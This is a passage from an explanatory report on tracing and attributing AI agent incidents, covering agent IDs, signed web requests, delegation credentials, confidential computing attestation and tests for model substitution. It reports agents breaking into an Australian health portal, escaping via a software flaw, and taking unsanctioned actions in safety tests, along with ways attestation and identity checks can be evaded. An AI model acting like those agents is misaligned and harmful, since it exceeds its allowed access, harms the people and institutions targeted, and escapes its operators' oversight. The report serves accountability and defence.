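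OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

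Australia's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Outside researchers had come fairly close to finding it. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki post from 21 June in which an agent asked for prescription data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues found an attempted break-in at that institute, but the three attempts they identified on urlquery.net did not include the Medicare portal, where an agent did reach non-public files.

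The government and the researchers also describe the activity at the institute differently. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "entirely normal" and said the agent had accessed only public information. Cable and colleagues saw no sign of a successful break-in, but the scan records contain attempts at one, which are not a normal use of a statistics site.

### Confirmation by the operator

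An operator's admission is usually the strongest evidence available to outsiders, because the operator can check its transcripts and has little reason to accept blame for somebody else's agent. An operator's silence is much harder to interpret. Axios reported that by 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki case. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used US government sites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had compromised those sites or obtained non-public information.

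An operator may not have investigated its agent's activity, or may not want to. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which four people familiar with the matter said that efforts to widen OpenAI's investigation of the wiki had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. Willison calls this denial quite narrow, but also thinks a cover-up would have made no sense when the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

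Outsiders may also contact the wrong organisation, even when they identify the model correctly. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but the institute was running both models. A victim who recognised the model would have contacted Anthropic or OpenAI first.

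When companies do disclose an incident, they often leave out details that would help identify similar agents later. The company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. As of 30 October, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures gave the exact model and version in only 12 per cent of the incidents, and a full account of the root cause in 24 per cent.

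These figures come from Manifold, which sells security for AI systems and so benefits if the problem looks serious. The median could still be too low, because the ledger cannot include incidents that companies have yet to disclose, and those from the summer of 2026 that are still secret will have long delays if they ever appear. The missing model names also make later investigations harder, because outsiders need confirmed examples from known models to compare with new traces.

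## Agent identifiers and proof of who authorised an action

Investigators could skip much of this work if agents had identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent run, much as every aircraft has its own tail number. The model's name is not enough, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

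### What an ID would contain, and who would issue it

The proposed ID has two parts, a unique identifier and a set of attributes. In the simplest design, the identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance, so the agent in the restaurant case might have had the identifier "lettings-agent-3:run-48213". The attributes would include a document describing the system, a list of past incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

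Those family links are useful when agents start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent sets up several sub-agents, possibly at different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably trace the original agent through internet addresses too, and that the IDs might only save them time.

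The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, would normally issue the ID. It can do this whenever a user starts a new session, but it can't see everything users do. A user can copy the contents of one session into another, which breaks the link between them, or combine two of the deployer's instances into a system of their own. People who run models on their own hardware have no deployer. For them, the paper suggests something like Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates to websites.

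The issuer must also be trustworthy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

The 2025 paper uses "identity binding" to mean establishing who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The agent's ID need not show the operator's name. A website might receive only confirmation that a real person is responsible, while an intermediary holds the name and reveals it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

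The 2024 paper recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. An official form that can close a restaurant for a day seems a good candidate for such an experiment.

### A signed web request, step by step

An ID that anyone can copy is no better than a browser name, which impostors already fake. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that addresses this problem by signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

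Suppose the software firm in the restaurant case had used it:

1. The firm generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
3. Before each request, its software writes a short text that includes the city's web address, the place where the public key can be found, a fingerprint of that key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires. It computes a signature from this text with the private key and attaches it to the request.
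4. The city's server fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. If it is valid, the server can log the firm's web address next to the form.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods in use, shows how the server can check a signature that it couldn't have produced. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key 7, and suppose that the software reduces the text to the number 4. The signature is

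4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The server then computes

16³ mod 33 = 4,

which matches. If somebody had altered the text so that it reduced to 5, the check would fail. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key from that.

The signature must cover the website's address but need not cover the page or the contents of the form. To protect the contents, the agent must also send a hash of them and sign that. Meunier and Major leave this optional, since most automated requests only fetch pages. In the restaurant case, a minimal signature would let the city show that the firm's key had signed a request to its website, but not that the request reported a cracked wall. Anyone who obtained the signature could also attach it to a different form on the same website until it expired. *Explaining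 Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

A valid signature would also identify only the firm, not which of its three hundred agents had acted, unless the firm gave each agent its own key. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for this reason. Amazon's browser service for agents signs with one key for the whole service, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans to offer each customer its own.

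### Standardisation and adoption

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF set up a working group that October. The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption gives it more standing than the individual drafts on audit records, but it is still a draft and is behind the schedule in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, which called for the group to submit finished specifications for approval in April 2026.

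OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but calls this experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as their main test. Cloudflare verifies signatures for the websites on its network, and so does its competitor Akamai, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents based on the same method.

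Most agents still don't seem to sign their requests. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT's agent did. Six looked like human visitors because they used ordinary browser names and home or local network addresses.

### A delegation chain, and how a shared credential breaks it

Web Bot Auth identifies only the agent. The working group's charter excludes identifying the end user, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later document. Proving who authorised an action therefore requires another kind of credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one in which a human owner specifies the agent, what it may do and for how long, and can withdraw the permission early.

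In a two-agent version of the restaurant case, an employee, Ruth, authorises a complaints agent at 17:00 to work through the backlog overnight. That agent passes one complaint to a reporting agent, which uses a browser tool to submit the city's form at 03:12.

| Holder | Chain recorded in the credential | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints agent | Ruth → complaints agent | Read the backlog, answer tenants, report hazards | 09:00 |
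| Reporting agent | Ruth → complaints agent → reporting agent | Report a hazard from complaint 17 | 03:30 |
| Browser tool | Ruth → complaints agent → reporting agent → browser tool | Submit one form on the city's page | 03:15 |

At each step, the holder shows its credential to an authorisation server, which signs a narrower one for the next agent or tool. If Pₖ is the set of actions that the k-th credential permits and tₖ is its expiry time, the server requires

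Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ and tₖ₊₁ ≤ tₖ.

No agent can pass on more authority than it received, and Ruth's identity stays in the record throughout. Someone who stole the browser tool's credential at 03:14 could submit at most one form and would have one minute to do it.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several variations that researchers have built, including a system that uses Macaroons, tokens whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. In others, an intermediary holds the passwords and carries out permitted requests, so the agent never has a password to leak. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes credentials with two time limits that depend on how much the agent is trusted. One limit ranges from one day for highly trusted agents to six hours for the least trusted, and the other from two hours to five minutes.

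If the reporting agent logs in with one key that the software firm uses for all sixty customers, every record from then on identifies the firm but not Ruth. The key must permit whatever any of the sixty customers might need, so it does not narrow the agent's permissions. It probably lasts for months. If the firm cancels it after the false report, all sixty customers lose their service.

The firm might still find Ruth by matching times in its own logs, but the chain was meant to replace that slow work. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when many research workloads shared one credential. Repairing the chain further down doesn't help, because one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it, according to a formal result cited in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

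Even an unbroken chain shows only that Ruth let the agents report hazards. The false report was within that permission, but the chain doesn't prove that she approved the words "cracked supporting wall".

Payment systems come closer to proving that a user approved an action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so an agent can't substitute a different purchase. This works when the user knows in advance what she is buying. To approve the report this way, Ruth would have had to read it before the agent sent it, but she had delegated the backlog to avoid doing that.

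### What NIST and the IETF published in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February it released a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST proposes to demonstrate existing commercial technology in its laboratories and turn the lessons into a practical guide for businesses. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which NIST's Ryan Galluzzo was due to discuss at a conference on 10 November, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

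Several IETF groups have produced more technical text. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that standards bodies mostly treat agents as "workloads" (pieces of running software) rather than users. An April draft announced by Sheffer (2026) lets workloads sign their requests to one another. A July draft from the IETF (2026) ties an access token to a key that its holder controls, so a stolen token would be useless without the key.

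The draft closest to Ruth's chain is Transaction Tokens, from March, which IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* summarises. It carries the identities of the user and the software, along with the permission, through a series of calls, but only within one "trusted domain", such as a single company's systems. The restaurant case involves a lettings company, a software firm and a city, and investigators lose the trail at the boundaries between them.

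### Stolen keys and misbehaving agents

Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. The signer could be someone who stole the key. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the owner can only remove it from the published list and wait for websites to refresh their saved copies. In the draft's example, a copy lasts 24 hours. If the owner discovered a theft at 14:00 and removed the key at once, a website that had fetched the list at 13:59 could keep accepting the thief's signatures until 13:59 the next day.

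Chan and colleagues (2024) warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. If someone misuses an innocent user's ID, that user may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. A signature also looks more authoritative than a browser name.

The signer might not even be an AI agent, since an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). A correctly identified agent can also behave badly. In October, Cloudflare announced that it would keep checking whether the bots it had verified respect websites' rules, because identity alone doesn't guarantee this (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). A signed request from a badly behaved agent still helps an investigator, because it gives them somebody to contact.

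### Agents that carry no identifier

Voluntary signing can't identify agents whose operators don't want to sign, as *FP-Agent* (2026) observes of AI browsing agents. It may also miss agents that have escaped. If a company's gateway adds the signatures, an agent that reaches the internet another way will send unsigned requests. An operator that websites have blocked can start again at a new web address, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent.

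Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those people make in an ordinary browser, and Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that websites slow down visitors without IDs instead of blocking them, and that services with serious consequences, such as large payments, could require an ID. The city could similarly hold unsigned hazard reports until somebody has phoned the sender.

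Lawmakers could go further and make operators liable for any harm their unsigned agents cause, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. A decent argument for this is that a company that signs its requests is currently easier to sue than one that doesn't, which puts responsible companies at a disadvantage. The public might well support the change. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* cites a survey of 2,026 US adults, 65 per cent of whom would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

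Such a rule would probably work on large AI companies, which have money to lose and whose agents investigators eventually traced in 2026. It would do little to deter an operator who expects never to be found, because the victim has to identify the operator before suing.

### The dispute over anonymity

The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues lists hindering whistleblowing and threatening personal safety among the drawbacks of identity binding. For example, a tenant who uses her own agent to report a dangerous wall to the city might not send the report if it carried her name, for fear that her landlord would find out and evict her. Their 2024 paper adds that websites could record an agent's ID wherever it goes, much as advertisers track people with cookies. For a long-running personal assistant, these records could reveal a great deal about its user.

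One answer is to give each user a pseudonym. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduced a proposal that the company is developing with the identity company Tools for Humanity. In its main example, as retold by Biometric Update, a personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one of them is guessing passwords, but it can see only Ezra, so it has to turn all four away. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent.

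As with the trace identifiers in audit records, a user is harder to track if she has a different pseudonym at each website. But this also prevents an investigator from linking an agent's visits to different websites, unless the agent's operator helps.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a design that reveals even less to websites. An organisation called an anchor vets the operator, perhaps by confirming that it is a registered company, and signs an endorsement. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement, without revealing whose, and receives a credential good for a limited number of requests. The website can cap each agent's traffic but can't tell one agent from another or link two visits by the same agent. Rescorla and Barnes worry that if websites can identify every bot, it will be trivially easy for them to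 discriminate against some.

The paper acknowledges that websites could not keep lists of banned bots or audit a particular bot's behaviour. If the false report had arrived with one of these credentials, the city would have known only that some vetted operator had sent it, and the anchor could not have identified that operator.

The IETF group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) gave the two approaches 40 minutes each, but in September the group adopted the draft for signed requests. Meunier also co-authored the anonymous credential system that Rescorla and Barnes build on, so the two camps aren't really rivals. The approaches also suit different uses. An agent that only reads public pages can do little harm beyond overloading a server, and a cap on its requests deals with that. An agent that files official reports or spends money can harm a particular person, who will want to know whom to hold responsible.

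For these agents, a pseudonym that only a court or similar authority can lift seems the best compromise. The city could block the pseudonym the same night without learning anyone's name. The restaurant owner, who needs a legal person to claim against, could ask a court to order the intermediary to name one. The frightened tenant would stay anonymous unless a court ordered her identity disclosed.

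This arrangement depends heavily on the court and the intermediary. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. They also warn that thieves could steal a database linking IDs to accounts, and that an overreaching government could demand it. The intermediary would have to keep the link for longer than it takes people to notice the harm, which was 72 days for the false tip in Philadelphia. It would also have to verify its customers' identities when they sign up, or the restaurant owner could win the court order and receive an invented name.

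## How confidential computing hides a workload and vouches for it

A signed web request identifies the holder of a key but not the software that used it. Confidential computing can provide some information about that software. It runs software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The processor can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there.

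Confidential computing prevents the compute provider from seeing inside a workload, but it can also give an auditor a new way to check what is running. If the software firm in the restaurant case moved its three hundred agents into TEEs, the compute provider could no longer read the agents' memory, even under a court order. But an auditor could check which version of the agent software the servers had started without ever visiting the data centre.

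### What the hardware protects

On most cloud servers, the hypervisor can read everything in memory, including data that the customer encrypts everywhere else. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a processor with a TEE commonly encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key where no software can read it. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data. Early TEEs needed specially written programs, but newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, so they can run ordinary software.

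Large models run on AI chips, so the protection has to extend to those chips too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The hardware protects prompts, outputs and weights in memory, and encrypts traffic between the processor and the AI chips and among the AI chips themselves.

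The compute provider keeps its billing records and can still measure traffic and power or turn the machine off. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing did not raise energy use, so power readings should be about as informative as they are without it. However, NVIDIA's chips switch off detailed profiling in confidential mode, because it could leak what they are processing.

A TEE does not protect data that the workload sends outside it. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a personal agent runs in a TEE on Amazon's servers but sends its prompts to Claude, so Anthropic can read them even though Amazon cannot. The agent in the restaurant case also called a model hosted elsewhere, so running the agent in a TEE would not have kept the false report out of the developer's log.

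### Attestation, step by step

Suppose the software firm publishes a version of its agent software that sends forms to a public authority only after a person has approved them. An auditor wants to know whether the firm's servers run that version.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a running measurement. If m is the measurement so far and c is the next piece, the new measurement is H(m ‖ H(c)).
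3. The auditor sends the machine a random number. The hardware signs the measurement together with that number, so the firm cannot pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. The auditor checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement equals the value computed from the published software.
5. If everything matches, the auditor can send confidential data that only this protected machine can decrypt.

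AI chips have their own keys. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a verification service checks the AI chip's report together with the processor's, usually once at startup, so the check does not delay individual requests.

As in a hash chain, the final measurement depends on every piece of software before it. The measurement would change if the firm removed the approval step or even corrected a spelling mistake, so every update needs a new published value.

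An attestation made at startup covers the software but not any particular action. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) have the hardware sign a hash of the user's input and the agent's response along with the measurement. If the restaurant report had come with such an attestation, the city could have confirmed that a known version of the software had produced that exact text.

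### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user can read a request, not even Apple's administrators. The servers have no remote command line and no general-purpose logging. Only the kinds of measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance can leave them.

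When a phone needs PCC, Apple's system offers it a small group of servers. The system cannot identify the phone's owner, because a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The phone checks each server's attestation against a public log of PCC software releases and encrypts the request only for servers that match. The server that handles the request deletes it after replying.

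The log stops Apple from secretly running a special version that saves requests. Phones refuse to send data to software that is not in the log, and Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry. Until then, phones may trust a release that no outsider has examined, although Apple could not later deny having run it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running releases on a Mac, source code for some of the security components, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

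PCC is unusually open about which software ran, but it is designed to keep no record of what the software did for a particular user. Individual requests are therefore unauditable under Nian and colleagues' definition. If a PCC-style service had written the false report, neither the company nor a court could recover the text from the service.

The hardware does not require this. Gloria Z suggests attested software that records some facts about each run, such as the computing power used, and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. The software could also pass flagged content to an automated reviewer inside another TEE. Users could check how much it records before sending it anything.

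In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Similar services from other companies

Google launched a comparable system for its Pixel phones in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025). It runs on Google's own AI chips, and Google says its administrators cannot access the workloads. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent memory on the servers, whereas PCC's rules forbid keeping user data on its servers after a request.

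Business customers have had fewer options. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found that Google's and Amazon's main model services did not offer inference inside a TEE, although both companies rent out protected machines. The same month, the Canadian company Cohere announced an encrypted version of its Model Vault service. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is designed to shut out the infrastructure provider, the model's developer and Cohere itself. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data.

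The largest AI developers are at an earlier stage. In June 2025, Anthropic published a design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced a closed test of its Private Inference service with a small group of companies but gave no date for a wider release.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, put the chance that both developers would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. It lists as a benefit that no subpoena could make the provider hand over users' queries. This would be a serious loss for investigators, because the developer often holds the only outside copy of what an agent wrote. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that protected hardware can run strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also lists incidents and appeals among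 the open problems, and people are most likely to need the text when there is an incident.

### What auditors can do with attestation

When an outside auditor tests a model, the developer may not want to share the weights, and the auditor may not want to share the questions, since the developer could prepare the model for them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) solve this by having both parties send their material, encrypted, into a TEE that neither can look inside. The TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score. An attestation ties that score to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, and goes into a public log.

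In one test, a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, was compressed to fit the available memory and run inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On general-knowledge questions it scored 51.4 per cent, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip.

The TEE produced 1.84 tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. The AI chip took about eight minutes and cost 12 cents for the same output, so the protected run was about 48 times as expensive. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that ratio compares an *unprotected* processor with the AI chip.) Most of the difference arose because Amazon's TEE had no AI chip. With the same number of processor cores, the protection reduced speed by only about 10 per cent.

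A verifier learned, without seeing the weights or the questions, that an identified model had obtained a certain score on an identified test. In the full design, a user can later receive an attestation that a particular answer came from the same model. This would catch a developer that submitted a cautious model for testing and then sold a different one. It would not show that the test was good or that the score reflected the model's full capabilities.

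Jin and colleagues applied attestation to agents. Their program places a published safety filter around a private agent and proves to users that the filter ran. The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification detected every attempt. Running inside the TEE made the agent about a third slower on average, and the larger server it needed cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

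### How much slower protected AI chips are

Newer AI chips have removed most of the speed penalty. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Workload on NVIDIA B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
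| Inference on one chip, with unmodified software | 35–39% |

Confidential computing doesn't slow the chips' calculations, but it does slow communication. Each command from the processor to an AI chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test with 181 commands per step, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Bundling does not help with training, where the chips constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt.

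Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also reports up to 98 per cent of normal speed. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested the older H200 chip and found a large slowdown for small jobs and a lesser one for larger jobs, which fits the same explanation.

The benchmarks used a single server, but training a frontier model takes thousands, and Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently. If the 10 to 13 per cent slowdown held at that scale, it would add roughly 9 to 13 days to a 90-day training run. That delay would be noticeable, but a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to accept it.

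### Approved software can still do harm

Attestation identifies the code that ran but does not show whether it worked well. One filter that Jin and colleagues tested missed 46 per cent of the unsafe messages in their sample. Each time, a user would still have received a valid proof that the filter had run. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. A filter for offensive text would also have passed the report of a cracked wall.

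OpenAI's July incident shows the same problem. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, software that OpenAI had installed on purpose. An attestation of that server would have been correct but given no warning.

The measurement may also leave out settings that change how the software behaves. Gloria Z points to an outside audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, in which the auditors stressed this problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking how AI assesses funding applications, describes a successful attestation as evidence that a machine was "launched with the approved software state". What happens after launch depends on how well the software resists interference.

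In November 2026, intruders got into the systems of Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell inference inside TEEs, without breaking the hardware protection. NEAR AI's code was public, and volunteers had been reviewing its releases since July. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports that the volunteers had flagged part of the weakness in August but missed the rest. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services use. A published measurement provides little assurance unless someone competent has reviewed the code it identifies.

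A proposed format called TRACE would bring attestation closer to recording what an agent did by adding the policies in force and the tools the agent used. OPAQUE (2026), the company that announced TRACE, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to adopt it. A signed list of tool calls would help an investigator more than a software version alone, but OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and its announcement gives no test results.

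### Trusting the manufacturer and the machine's owner

Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, even without a chip. For most servers, the manufacturer is Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. When PCC runs on Apple's own chips, Apple makes the hardware, writes the software and runs the service, so relying on the attestation means trusting Apple. The public log and the outside researchers make lying riskier for Apple, but they do not remove the need for that trust. The version in Google's data centres requires less trust in Apple, because Apple requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak user data.

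Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the hardware it trusts. But the weights and the questions would then have to enter every TEE, and breaking any one of them would expose both.

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat some of these protections. Apple tries to limit this risk by inspecting and sealing its servers, and by making it hard to steer a chosen user's requests to a particular machine. These measures may be enough against a dishonest technician, but they are much less reassuring when an auditor wants to check a developer's own data centre, because the developer controls physical access to the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators can depend on it.

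Even a perfect attestation covers only the machine that produced it. The owner could show an auditor one compliant virtual machine and run another that the auditor never hears about. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1 per cent of the capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that rate, the hidden share would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to restrict the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty that sets its strict limit at that number of operations. To rule out hidden computation on this scale, the auditor needs a way to account for all the chips, including those that produce no attestations.

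## Checking which model ran and what a data centre computed

When a service offers no attestation, its customers have to judge from its answers whether it runs the model it names. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the named one, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. It may also send requests to another model when the named one is busy.

Unofficial resellers seem to substitute one model for another fairly often. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such resellers whose services had been used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses where software can call a model) from three of the resellers for writing habits that distinguish one model from another. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per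 cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These tests are good evidence of substitution but not proof, and the other 14 resellers may be better or worse.

A wrong model name can be worse for an investigator than no name. If the software firm in the restaurant case had bought its access from such a reseller, its log could contain the name of a model that never processed the complaint.

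### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer settles little, because software chooses each token partly at random and the same model can answer the same prompt in many ways. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard way to ask whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, then estimates the distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

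MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. In the version that worked best, k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and the service does so 60 per cent of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service had also answered "yes" 80 per cent of the time, the distance would be zero.

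When there are few answers, chance alone produces some distance between the two sets. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the sets together, split them again and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were as far off as a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints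 passed. The paper discloses this.)

The MMD test works much less well if a provider substitutes only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), it did no better than chance when a quantised copy answered 20 per cent of requests. Other methods did badly even without this mixing. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised models from the originals, and asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer. The best evidence came from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token, but many providers do not supply them.

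*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is considerably better at detecting partial substitution. It relies on the fact that a provider's honest choices, such as a different randomness setting, shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model makes a few answers very unusual. The auditor runs the claimed model to calculate how surprising it finds each answer, and converts this to a score:

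z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The auditor then adjusts the assumed randomness until the scores balance around zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, about 0.27 out of 200 honest answers would score above 3 on average. In practice, the auditor sets the threshold by running the claimed model under many plausible settings.

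When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions. An adapted MMD test detected nothing in the two settings where the researchers compared the two methods. The method was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it never detected a 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests.

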